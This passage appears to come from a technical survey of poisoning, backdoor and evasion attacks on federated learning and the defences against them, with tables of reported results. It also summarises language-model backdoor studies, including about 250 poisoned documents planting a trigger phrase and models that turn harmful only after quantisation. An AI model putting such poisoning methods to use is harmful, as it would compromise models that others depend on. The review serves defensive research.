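*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), by Naseri and colleagues, repeated Sun and colleagues' experiment and then tested stronger privacy, with either each client (local DP) or a trusted server (central DP) adding noise.

On EMNIST without a defence, the backdoor worked on about 88% of its inputs after 300 rounds, while accuracy on the main task fell only from 94% to 92%. Weak DP with a clipping threshold of 5 cut the backdoor's success rate to 16% with little effect on the main task. The defences worked less well on text. On tweets, clipping left the backdoor with a 43% success rate, and adding noise reduced that to about 35%. On Reddit comments, clipping left three backdoors with success rates of 60% to 70%.

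Local DP with $\varepsilon = 3$ left the EMNIST model with 62% accuracy on its main task, compared with about 90% under clipping. By the earlier definition, local DP at this setting fails at a tolerance of 5 points even without an attack.

Naseri and colleagues found that both forms of DP reduced backdoors but lowered accuracy by different amounts. Both also made it harder to tell whether a record was in the training data. Neither prevented property inference, which deduces general facts about a participant's data, because hiding one record does little to hide a pattern shared by thousands. Weak DP suppressed the EMNIST backdoor well but did not give participants reasonable privacy. The strength of a privacy guarantee is therefore a poor guide to how well the same clipping and noise will stop a particular attack.

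### Training a model to hide its sources

*Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Hayes and Ohrimenko, 2019) reports a defence that improved both robustness and one kind of privacy. Up to about twenty organisations send data to a trusted server, which trains one model on all of it, unlike in federated averaging. The attacker can change only its own data. A party receives the joint model only if that model outperforms one trained on the party's data alone, so the attacker must also supply useful records.

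The attacker tries to create a false association. For example, a bank could make rejected mortgage applications appear linked to a particular race or gender, hoping that other banks will turn away good customers. Hayes and Ohrimenko tested this attack with ten parties on census records, credit card records and newsgroup posts. They measured how often the model gave the attacker's chosen label to records with the chosen attribute. When 5% of all training records were contaminated, the rate rose from 0% to 22% on the census data and from 11% to 23% on the credit data. The model classified newsgroup posts containing the word "Computer" as being about baseball 37% of the time, up from 0%. The joint models still outperformed the local ones, so the victims would have accepted them.

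The defence trains a second network, $g$, to guess from the main model's predictions which party supplied a record. The main model, $f$, learns to predict the right label while making that guess fail:

$$\min_f \max_g\; \big(c\,L_g - L_f\big)$$

Here $L_f$ and $L_g$ are higher when $f$ and $g$ predict better, and $c$ sets how much weight training gives to hiding which party supplied the data. Hayes and Ohrimenko call this "adversarial training", but it involves no adversarial examples. The method works because a false association that appears only in the attacker's data helps $g$ identify the attacker, so training pushes $f$ to ignore it.

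A short proof makes this precise. Let $F$ be the model's predictions, $Q$ the party's identity and $Z$ the contamination, and let $H$ measure uncertainty. If knowing the party completely determines the contamination, then

$$H(F\mid Q) \le H(F\mid Z) \le H(F)$$

If the predictions reveal nothing about the party, the first and last terms are equal. The middle term must then equal them too, so the predictions do not depend on the contamination either. But the assumption is strong. An attacker who contaminated 5% of the census data would have altered only half of its own 2,000 records, so knowing that a record came from the attacker would not reveal whether it was contaminated. Training may also fail to find a model that hides the party perfectly.

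The defence did better in experiments than these limits suggest. On the census data, it brought the false association close to the level in a model trained by one victim alone, whatever fraction of the attacker's records was contaminated. A variant of the defence still reduced the association when the attacker controlled seven of the ten parties. This is consistent with the earlier limit of one half, which applies to rules that use only updates, because here the server has the records and can tell who sent each one.

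Hayes and Ohrimenko measured leakage separately, on clean census records divided among nine parties by occupation. Without the defence, a network could identify which party had supplied a record in 64.2% of cases. The defence reduced this to 19.3%, compared with 11.1% for random guessing, and lowered the model's accuracy only from 71.5% to 70.9%. Accuracy could fall further where parties differ for legitimate reasons, because the defence suppresses real differences between them as well as fabricated ones.

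### Seventeen defences compared

Most studies test a few attacks against a few defences in their own set-up. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. It used two training algorithms and divided the data evenly or unevenly, for 2,040 combinations in all. Every client took part in every round.

FLTrust, DnC and FLAME are three of the more successful defences. In FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset. It ignores client updates that point away from this reference, rescales the others to the reference's length and weights each by the cosine of its angle to the reference. If the server's update is (1, 0), a client's update of (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6) and gets a weight of 0.8, while (−10, 0) gets no weight. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes those that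 lie furthest along it. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards outliers, clips the rest and adds noise.

The table averages the results over both algorithms and both divisions of the data. Accuracy is measured under attacks meant to degrade the whole model. Success is the percentage of chosen inputs on which a targeted attack or backdoor worked, so lower is better.

| Defence | MNIST accuracy | MNIST targeted success | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 targeted success |
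|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 76.7 | 57.2 | 57.9 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 75.6 | 65.4 | 54.5 |
| Median | 72.5 | 42.4 | 68.8 | 54.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 69.2 | 61.8 | 62.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 29.1 | 60.2 | 9.0 |
| MultiKrum | 57.2 | 32.5 | 64.6 | 8.6 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 53.2 | 69.8 | 17.6 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 22.2 | 67.4 | 17.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 18.8 | 72.0 | 46.3 |

The best defence depends on the attacker's goal. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust keeps the highest accuracy under attacks that degrade overall performance, but it lets nearly half of the targeted attacks through. Krum stops most of the targeted attacks, yet on MNIST it protects accuracy less well than plain averaging. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe this as a difference between model poisoning and data poisoning. But five of their seven "data poisoning" attacks also manipulate training or updates, so the comparison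 doesn't separate the attacker's goal from its access.

Norm clipping barely reduces the success of targeted attacks, which seems to contradict Sun and colleagues. It probably has little effect here because hostile clients act in every round and some attacks are designed to keep their updates small. Sun and colleagues' result may still hold for a few attackers who appear occasionally and send very large updates.

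The defences were much less reliable when clients had different data. MinSum, an attack that keeps false updates close to the honest ones, reduced average MNIST accuracy across the defences from 96.9% to 87.9% when clients had similar data and sent a gradient after every step. When their data differed, it reduced accuracy from 93.7% to 26.0%. Honest updates vary more when clients' data differ, so a harmful update can deviate further without standing out. Zhang, Liu and colleagues concluded that almost no defence was robust under these conditions.

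Even a defence with a good average across attacks may be insufficient, because it could stop nine attacks completely and fail against the tenth.

### Hostile clients that never communicate

Many of the strongest attacks assume that hostile clients share information while they prepare their updates. That is hard to arrange across thousands of phones, and the traffic could expose the attackers. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes this assumption. Each hostile client has access only to its own data, its own training software and the shared models it has received. It cannot see other clients' updates and does not know which defence the server uses. The hostile clients still share a goal, for example because the same malware infected them all.

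Each hostile client uses the shared model's movement in past rounds to estimate how large a harmful change it can make. By default, 20% of clients were hostile, and the aim was to reduce accuracy on all inputs. Mouri and colleagues report that the attack defeats eight defences across six datasets, though the damage varies widely. On MNIST, accuracy fell by about 12 points with the median or MultiKrum, 15 with the trimmed mean and 79 with FLAME. FLAME had been among the better defences in the 2025 benchmark, which did not include this attack. FLAME and four other defences failed even when only 5% of clients were hostile.

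FLTrust was the most robust defence. In a simulation with 50,000 clients, of which the server picked 500 per round, XFED reduced accuracy under FLTrust by only 1.8 points, but MinSum, whose attackers communicate with each other, unlike XFED's, reduced it by 6.9 points. FLTrust is therefore insufficient even in this simulation if the largest acceptable loss of accuracy is 5 points.

FLTrust also needs clean data that resemble the clients' data. On a dataset of customer purchases, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as the mix of classes in the server's sample became more skewed. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust when such data are available, and MultiKrum when they are not and fewer than 20% of clients are hostile. The experiment does not establish whether an attacker could control that many devices, but it does show that most of these defences are unsafe even when attackers cannot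 communicate with each other.

### Relying on clients known to be honest

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which the server must know at least two clients that are certain to be honest, but needs no clean data. The server reduces all updates to the two dimensions in which they vary most and groups those that lie close together, using the distance between two of the known honest updates as the threshold. It then averages the group it identifies as honest. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of that group to help bring honest clients with unusual data back into it.

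The defence did well in tests with 20 clients on images and 50 on news recommendation. On CIFAR-10, with up to 60% of clients hostile, its accuracy never fell below 80.4%, compared with 82.0% for plain averaging without an attack. Accuracy fell below 20% with Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. The known honest clients give the server evidence beyond the updates, so the proof that no rule can work when half the clients are hostile does not apply.

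The 60% figure is a maximum, however, because hostile clients decided in each round whether to attack or behave honestly. If each of 12 hostile clients attacked half the time, an average round would contain six false updates out of 20, well short of a majority.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence and hid its changes in the dimensions the server discards. With 60% of clients hostile, accuracy in what appears to be the digit task was 94.7%, about 4.7 points below undefended training without an attack. That is just within a tolerance of 5 points, but they tested only this one adaptive attack and did not test backdoors or data poisoning. The defence also requires the server to see individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. A group of hospitals might be able to vouch for two of its members, but this would be much harder for a company that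 trains on strangers' phones.

### Counting poisoned documents

Nearly all of these experiments describe the attacker's strength as a percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this can be seriously misleading. They trained large language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. The attacker could only add documents to the training data, and its backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

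About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, while 100 did not work reliably. That was enough even for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, showed the same pattern.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens normally used to train the smallest model, but only 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents, more than 20 times the number that was enough.

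A threat model that limits the attacker to a fixed percentage of the data therefore allows more poisoned records as the dataset grows. For the largest model, a limit of 0.001% allows 2.6 million poisoned tokens, six times what the attack needed. A developer who assumes that an attacker must control at least 0.001% of the data to do harm would overlook this attack. It is safer to state both the number of poisoned records and the size of the dataset. The DP group bound is already stated in records, but it is useful only for a handful of them, far fewer than 250.

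The finding does not transfer directly to federated learning, because Souly and colleagues trained each model centrally. In federated averaging, every additional honest client reduces the weight of a hostile update, and the proofs about robust aggregation depend on the share of clients that are hostile. But additional honest clients may do little to correct a backdoor if none of them holds the inputs that activate it, as in the experiments with rare aeroplanes. So a test with two hostile clients among 200 does not show how many an attacker would need among a million. The answer would be 10,000 if the required share stayed constant, or two if the required number did.

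## Experiments with insiders who attack after training or at both stages

Every attacker in the previous section had to submit a harmful record or update during training, so the server had some chance of noticing it. A participant who trains honestly and attacks later gives the server nothing harmful to detect during training. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, call this an internal evasion attack. In their example, a spammer joins a federation that trains email filters, uses its own copy of the filter to write messages that get through, and sends them to the other members.

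No check during training can distinguish this attacker from an honest client, because it sends the server exactly what an honest client would. A check that wrongly flags 1% of honest clients will also flag 1% of these attackers. A stricter check would catch more attackers, but it would expel honest clients at the same rate.

### Sharing a model with the attacker

Kim, Madaan and colleagues divided each of three datasets unevenly among 40 clients and let every client attack every other. The attacks used ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and limited the total change to each image to a Euclidean length of 4.5, so the results are not directly comparable with those of studies that limit the change to each pixel.

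The experiment compared three ways of training. Federated averaging gives all clients the same model, and local training leaves each client to learn alone. The third method, FedEM, is a form of personalised federated learning, in which clients cooperate but end up with different models. They jointly train a few component models, here three, and client $c$ combines them in its own proportions:

$$h_c = \sum_{m} \pi_{c,m}\, h_m$$

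One client might weight the components 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. An attacker has the components but does not know the victim's weights.

The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training. The outsider did not take part in training and prepared its images on a separately trained model.

| Training | No attack | Insider attack | Outsider attack |
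|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 93 | 0 | 2 |
| Local models | 38 | 33 | 38 |
| Personalised models | 76 | 13 | 21 |
| Shared, with adversarial training | 80 | 30 | 77 |
| Local, with adversarial training | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Personalised, with adversarial training | 66 | 48 | 62 |

The first three rows show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Sharing a model makes it much more accurate, but also gives the attacker the victim's exact parameters. An insider's attack lowers the accuracy of local models by only 5 points, but their accuracy was already poor. This trade-off did not appear on a fake-news detection task, where local models were 79% accurate and the shared model only 61%, so clients had nothing to gain from sharing.

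With adversarial training, the outsider reduces the shared model's accuracy only from 80% to 77%, but the insider reduces it to 30% because it can compute its attack on the adversarially trained model itself. A federation that tested this defence only against outsiders would badly overestimate how well it works.

Kim, Madaan and colleagues combine personalisation with adversarial training in a method called pFedDef. It raises accuracy under insider attack from 30% to 48%, the 60% relative gain they report. That is still 45 points below the undefended shared model without an attack, so the defence is far from sufficient at a tolerance of 5 points. It also lowers accuracy by 27 points when there is no attack. Against outsiders, it does worse than the hardened shared model, so the better choice depends on whether the likely attacker took part in training.

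pFedDef seems to work by making clients' models disagree mainly about altered images. Adding adversarial training to personalisation raised the distance between two models' decision boundaries only from 6.8 to 8.8 for ordinary images, but from 4.5 to 32.7 in the directions an attack would take. Attackers with different mixtures of the components can pool their changes to an image. This made attacks on ordinary personalised models more successful, but pFedDef still resisted them. However, all these attacks used gradients, and none forced a particular wrong answer.

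In a simpler form of personalisation, clients continued to train the hardened shared model on their own data. This raised its robustness to about the level of pFedDef, but too much of this training reduced ordinary accuracy.

Personalisation may make training more vulnerable, because robust aggregation rules do not necessarily work when clients update several component models. Kim, Madaan and colleagues warn that a client could damage the components by sending very large random updates. Personalisation could therefore improve a federation's protection against attacks at inference but weaken it against attacks during training.

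### Insiders who cannot read the model

A participant does not always have usable access to the shared model. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, point out that a phone's owner would have to break into an app such as Google's keyboard, or decrypt its messages, to extract the parameters. Their attackers behave honestly during training but afterwards have only their own data, which they use to train a substitute model.

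Li, Gao and Wang divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients. They measured how often altered images that fooled the substitute also fooled the federated model, counting only images that both models had classified correctly before alteration. The rate was 70% with data from five clients and 80% with data from seven. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, raised these rates to 81% and 85%. In the paper's abstract, they give a lower figure of 3% for the share of clients needed to exceed 80%.

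Hiding the parameters therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Images prepared on a second federated model trained on the full dataset fooled the target 99.8% of the time. A few colluding clients with no access to the model can achieve most of that success rate if their data resemble everyone else's. Fewer attacks transferred when clients' data differed more.

Li, Gao and Wang also compared how well federated and centrally trained models resist direct attacks, and the evidence for a general federated advantage is mixed. Federated models were more robust when the central model's training was stopped early so that both had equal ordinary accuracy. With adversarial training, and with both models about 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, the federated model kept 36% accuracy under attack and the central one 23%. After full training, the central model kept 46% and the federated model 39%.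 On a larger set of photographs, the federated model stayed ahead even after full training.

### Adversarial training across many clients

*FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of adversarial training in federated learning. Each client generates adversarial examples from its own images, trains on a mix of these and unaltered images, and sends the server an ordinary update. With 51 clients holding equal shares of the data, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 35.6%, close to the 38.6% achieved with central training. The gap was wider on images of clothing, where accuracy was 69.4% with federated training and 80.4% with central training.

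A more realistic test used handwriting from 3,500 people and only three clients per round. Training failed to converge when adversarial examples made up half or all of each batch, but it worked when they made up 10% for the first 200 rounds and 80% after that. The final model was 33.7% accurate under attack and 72.3% accurate without one, compared with 0% and 82.6% for an undefended model. A more thorough PGD attack, with 40 random starting points and 100 steps, reduced robustness by another 10% to 20%. Finding such a schedule takes many trial runs, and Zizzo and colleagues note that not every federation can do them because the data are not readily accessible.

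Recent results show that uneven data remain a serious problem. Xiong and colleagues tested adversarial training against four attacks transferred from another client's model. With CIFAR-10 divided evenly, one of their two networks stayed between 78% and 84% accurate. With the data divided unevenly, it fell to between 45% and 49%. Their own addition splits each image $x$ into components by singular value decomposition and learns a mask $M$ that weakens the components attackers exploit:

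$$x = U\Sigma V^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad U(\Sigma \odot M)V^{\top}$$

This raised the range to between 50% and 54%. On photographs of house numbers, also divided unevenly, no result exceeded 37%.

These findings do not necessarily conflict with the benefit of personalisation. Uneven data should make clients' models differ, but Xiong and colleagues used FedProx, whose penalty keeps the models close together. The uneven data probably made adversarial training harder without making the models different enough to block a transferred attack.

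*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies personalised adversarial training to large pretrained image models. Clients train and share small add-on modules and keep their final classification layers private, which greatly reduces the amount of data they exchange. With 15 clients on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 57.5%, compared with 42.5% for federated averaging with ordinary adversarial training.

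Oddly, the model trained by federated averaging was only 39.3% accurate on unaltered images but 42.5% to 48.0% accurate under four different attacks. An attacker can always leave an image alone, so accuracy under the worst attack cannot exceed accuracy without one. Either the attacks were weak or accuracy with and without attacks was measured on different sets of images. In both cases, the results are a poor guide to accuracy under the worst attack.

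*FedAPT* (2025) extends the approach to models that relate images to text. It hardens the prompts given to such a model instead of retraining the whole model, and reports better accuracy than five other methods on eleven datasets, both with and without an attack.

### Hostile clients that undo the hardening

Adversarial training gives train-time attackers a new target, the model's robustness. They can destroy it while leaving ordinary accuracy largely intact, so that anyone can fool the model later.

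Zizzo and colleagues tested whether robust aggregation prevents this. They made as many of the 51 clients hostile as each rule can tolerate. That was 24 for Krum and the trimmed mean, and 12 for Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and combines them with a form of trimmed mean. Against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, the attackers sent updates that differed slightly from the average but stayed within the normal spread of honest ones. Against Krum, they sent a model with masked gradients. The table gives percentage accuracy on handwritten digits.

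| Rule | Ordinary accuracy, honest clients | Ordinary accuracy, hostile clients | Robust accuracy, honest clients | Robust accuracy, hostile clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 99.0 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 46.2 |
| Bulyan | 99.1 | 96.6 | 92.7 | 79.0 |
| Krum | 97.4 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 0.3 |

With the trimmed mean, ordinary accuracy fell by 5 points and robust accuracy by almost 47, and the 46.2% was only a peak, after which the model soon declined. Krum's result is more troubling because the attackers also corrupted the result of the test that the server would probably use to check the model. Under that test, standard PGD, the sabotaged model appeared to be 82.0% accurate under attack. When the researchers rescaled the model's outputs before computing gradients, they found that the true figure was 0.3%.

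*Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack whose only aim is this hidden loss of robustness. In its simplest form, one client uses model replacement to swap the adversarially trained model for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 42.7% to 0.4%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.0% because adversarial training had lowered it. If the server monitored only ordinary accuracy, the attack would look like an improvement.

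That attacker has to submit an ordinary model, which a participant in a hardened federation would not normally have. Kim, Li and colleagues let a few of the 40 clients make one by retraining the shared model together on their own data. Ten rounds of retraining were enough to remove its robustness. With very few attackers, the retrained model also became less accurate on ordinary images, which would make the attack easier to notice.

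Robust aggregation stopped the attack when it took place in a single round. Robust accuracy stayed at 42.3% with the trimmed mean and 41.6% with the median. The attackers then spread the change over many rounds. Each step can be small because a model's robustness declines gradually as its parameters move from the hardened version towards the ordinary one. The next table gives the percentage of robust accuracy left after 20 rounds, assuming that all 40 clients took part in each. The hybrid rule uses the median for the five of the network's 21 layers where hardened and ordinary models differ most, and the trimmed mean for the rest.

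| Hostile clients | Values trimmed at each end | Trimmed mean | Hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 12.0 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 8 | 12.1 | 23.7 |

Ordinary accuracy stayed between 78% and 83%. In every row, hostile clients outnumbered the values trimmed at each end, so the results do not contradict the proof for the trimmed mean. They show how much robustness a server can lose by underestimating the number of attackers, even by one.

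The median largely withstood the attack until more than half the clients were hostile. But when only 15 of the 40 clients had the resources to generate adversarial examples, honest updates differed more, and the model trained with the median was about 20% less robust than when all clients generated equal shares. For the trimmed mean, the reduction was 14%.

Kim, Li and colleagues prefer the hybrid rule to the median partly for privacy. They treat the trimmed mean as a linear function of the updates, which a server could compute without seeing each one. This is a mistake, because a server using ordinary secure aggregation can compute neither the trimmed mean nor the median. If the server can see the updates, it has little reason to use the hybrid rule, which gives weaker protection than the median.

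Poisoned data can have a similar effect without any false updates. *Deferred Poisoning* (2024) describes poisoned data that leaves a centrally trained model performing normally during training and validation but makes the finished model extremely vulnerable to small changes in its inputs. A federation that relies on adversarial training therefore needs to keep measuring robust accuracy, using several kinds of attack.

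### Weights that misbehave once rounded

Sometimes the operator unknowingly completes the attack by quantising the model. Operators often quantise to save memory, and in the experiments described earlier it also made some transferred attacks less effective. But many full-precision models round to the same quantised model, so a train-time attacker can look for one that behaves well at full precision and badly after rounding.

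Hong and colleagues showed in 2021 that an image classifier can be trained so that quantisation activates a general loss of accuracy, errors on chosen images, or a backdoor. One compromised model worked with several quantisation methods, and colluding clients could plant the backdoor through federated learning. Of the remedies they tried, only retraining consistently removed the problem. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that a large language model can likewise appear harmless until a user applies a common quantisation method, and then, for example, write insecure code. In 2025 they extended the attack to a more complex format that is popular for running language models on personal computers.

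Checks on the full-precision model cannot rule out a backdoor that becomes active only after quantisation, and checks on the quantised model may also miss it if nobody knows its trigger. In a federation, honest updates probably make the attack harder, because the attackers need the final parameters to round to particular values and do not control those parameters alone. Still, an operator who quantises a model partly to frustrate an inference-time attacker can activate a backdoor planted during training.

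### Predicting which attacks reinforce each other

In both robustness unhardening and quantisation-activated backdoors, one attack prepares for another. The two attackers may be different people who trade information or share costs. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a general method for predicting which pairs of attacks reinforce each other. The method is based on 28 papers about poisoning that helps a later attack and 12 about pairs of attacks on finished models.

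The method compares what the first attack changes with what the second one needs. For poisoning, it considers three things:

- how many rare, unusual records the training data contain
- how differently the model behaves on different datasets, such as records it was trained on and records it was not
- how differently it behaves towards different groups of people

The method predicts that the two attacks reinforce each other if poisoning increases one of these and the second attack works better when it is high, and that they do not if the effects point in opposite directions. When both attacks come after training, the comparison is instead about knowledge the first attack might yield, such as data that resemble the training set or a close copy of the model.

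The method predicts that poisoning makes later adversarial examples more effective, because poison adds rare records and models are easier to fool on rare classes. This explanation fits poisoned data better than manipulated updates, since the clients in the unhardening experiment overwrote the model's robustness directly and did not need to add rare records.

Poisoning can also help an attacker who wants private information. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) cites a 2022 study by Tramèr and colleagues showing that poisoned models are more vulnerable to membership inference, which reveals whether a record was in the training data. For example, an attacker who wants to know whether another hospital trained on a certain patient's X-ray can add several copies of the image with the wrong label. If the genuine record is absent, the model learns the wrong label confidently.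 If it is present, it pulls the model back towards the right label, so the model's output for that image reveals whether the hospital trained on it.

Because the poison targets a single image, it may hardly change overall accuracy, so a defence judged only by accuracy could pass even if privacy got much worse. Differential privacy (DP) protects better here because its guarantee for a record holds even if all the other records are poisoned. Poisoning can bring the leak closer to the limit set by $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but not beyond it.

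Duddu and colleagues tested five pairs that nobody had studied before. The table gives one representative result for each.

| First attack | Second attack | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Copying the model by querying it | No help | The copy agreed with the original on 84.4% of CIFAR-10 images, down from 89.6% |
| Copying the model | Deducing the make-up of the training data | Help | Accuracy rose from 70% to 99% on photographs of celebrities |
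| Reconstructing training records | Membership inference | Help | Members identified rose from 1.5% to 3.5%, at a false-alarm rate of 1% |
| Reconstructing training records | Deducing a sensitive attribute, such as sex | Help | A score on which guessing gets 50 rose from 69.3 to 74.0 |
| Reconstructing training records | Deducing the make-up of the training data | Help | Accuracy rose from 63.4% to 87.7% on photographs of celebrities |

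All five results agree with the predictions, but some are much stronger than others. Copying the model made it far easier to infer whether one sex made up 45% or 55% of the training photographs. The gain in membership inference was small, and it shrank when the attacker replaced three quarters, rather than half, of its own data with imperfect reconstructions.

The poisoning result is hard to interpret because the poison reduced the original model's accuracy from 87.4% to 78.2%. The copy was 78.9% accurate, so the thief still got a model as good as the one it was stealing. The lower agreement is some evidence that copying became harder, but a less damaging poison would have made a fairer test. The amount of poison is also unclear, since the rates are 5% to 20% in the results but 0.05% to 0.2% in the text.

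*Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), a summary by the Aalto SSG research group, describes the method as accurate at predicting new collusions. Five tests are not much support for that, especially since the method predicts reinforcement for 36 of the 37 pairs it lists. Always predicting reinforcement would have been right in four of the five tests. None of the tests had a second attacker who wanted the model to make mistakes, so the method relies on earlier papers for poisoning followed by adversarial examples. Duddu and colleagues call the method heuristic and note that it rests on correlations, not proven causes.

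They also recognise that an attacker with enough access does not need an accomplice. Someone who already has the model's parameters gains nothing from a partner who steals a copy. In federated learning, many clients have the parameters from the first round, so one hostile hospital can weaken the model during training and exploit the weakness afterwards. A threat model that assigns these attacks to separate parties, each with only part of the access, would miss that hospital's attack.

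## Poisoning re-tested under the conditions of deployed systems

Most of the experiments described so far gave the attacker a large share of the clients, often 20% or more, or a place in every round. Both are hard to get in a federation of millions of phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) asked how much an attacker with plausible resources could degrade a model's overall performance. They concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice and that norm clipping protects it well enough.

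Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs such systems. They were well placed to know production conditions, but their employer also had an interest in the results. The experiments were simulations on public datasets, not tests of a live system.

### Which attackers are realistic

An attacker can change either clients' data or their model updates, may or may not see the shared model, and can act once before training or repeatedly during it. These three choices give eight threat models, of which Shejwalkar and colleagues call two practical. In one, the attacker poisons clients' data once, before training, without seeing the model. In the other, the attacker breaks into clients' devices, sees the model whenever the server selects one of those devices, and repeatedly manipulates their updates.

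They reject the other six as contradictory or pointless. Two involve an attacker who rewrites updates without seeing the model, although anyone who can rewrite updates can also read the model. Three involve an attacker who sees the model but only poisons data or acts only once, even though the same access would allow a stronger attack. The last involves an attacker who keeps adapting its data to a model it cannot see.

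The argument against the three threat models in which the attacker can see the model is the weakest, because seeing the model may be much easier than controlling many clients. An attacker could break into one phone, read an occasional copy of the model, and use it to design poisoned data for thousands of other phones. One of the paper's data attacks comes close to this. The attacker trains a substitute model on the data of the clients it controls, then gives each record the label to which the substitute assigns the lowest probability.

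The limits on the number of compromised clients matter more. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow at most 0.1% of clients to have poisoned data and at most 0.01% to send manipulated updates, whereas earlier studies of attacks that degrade a model's general performance assumed 20% to 50%. These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, so they are informed estimates rather than measurements. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. At the paper's price of about $25 per phone, 0.01% would cost $2.5 million and 25% would cost over $6 billion. The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and keep its code compatible with an app that changes often, and could probably earn more by using that much access to steal passwords.

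The study dismisses manipulated updates altogether for federations of organisations, on the grounds that banks and hospitals sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, and that an intruder would have to remain inside their systems throughout training. The only attackers in this part of the study are therefore customers or patients who supply false records. These records had no noticeable effect on a simulated federation of 50 organisations, even with plain averaging. The study did not test the hostile hospital of the earlier examples, which it excludes by assumption.

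### Accuracy when few clients are hostile

The table gives the percentage accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues report in their introduction for plain averaging. FEMNIST is a version of the EMNIST handwriting data described earlier, and Purchase contains shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
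| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

These losses are far smaller than earlier work had suggested, but plain averaging is still insufficient if the largest acceptable loss is 5 points, because model poisoning causes losses of 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase. However, the paper's results section contradicts the FEMNIST figures. It reports losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, making data poisoning the more damaging attack.

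The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as a small loss. To justify studying general degradation, it calls a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant, because a competitor could profit from it and the operator might never notice. Later it describes losses of 2 and 5 points as very low.

The CIFAR-10 result for model poisoning comes from a simulation with 1,000 clients, so a hostile share of 0.01% would be a tenth of a client. The experiment must have represented this share indirectly, perhaps by making a hostile client appear less often.

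### How often the server picks a hostile client

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to random selection, since most rounds include no hostile client. If a share $p$ of clients is hostile and the server picks $n$ of them at random from a large population, the chance that a round includes at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The next table applies this formula to their FEMNIST simulation and to Google's Japanese keyboard run, described earlier, assuming that the same shares of the devices in Google's run were hostile.

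| Federation | Clients per round | Hostile share | Hostile clients per round, on average | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST simulation, 34,000 clients | 50 | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| FEMNIST simulation, 34,000 clients | 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Japanese keyboard, 35.5 million devices | 6,500 | 0.01% | 0.65 | 48% |
| Japanese keyboard, 35.5 million devices | 6,500 | 0.1% | 6.5 | Over 99% |

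Random selection therefore protects plain averaging only when rounds are small. In a federation the size of Google's, a hostile client would take part in almost half of all rounds even at the lower limit. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found in their tests that selecting more clients per round made model poisoning more effective against plain averaging.

Their scoring also hides late damage, because they record the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies its update by a huge number, such as $10^{20}$, and they observe that a single selected attacker then prevents any further learning. In the FEMNIST simulation with 0.01% of clients hostile, the first hostile update arrives after about 200 rounds on average, and the chance that the server selects no hostile client in 500 rounds is only about 8%. The reported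 accuracy is therefore probably the level the model reached before the first hostile update.

That score is fair if the operator tests every version and can return to the best one. Without such tests, the operator would usually end up with a useless model. Plain averaging therefore needs at least a check for extremely large updates, which norm clipping provides.

### Why clipping looked sufficient

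With norm clipping, one hostile client can move the average of $n$ updates by at most $C/n$, where $C$ is the threshold. On average, $pn$ hostile clients take part in each round, so over $T$ rounds their updates can directly move the model by at most

$$T \times pn \times \frac{C}{n} = pTC$$

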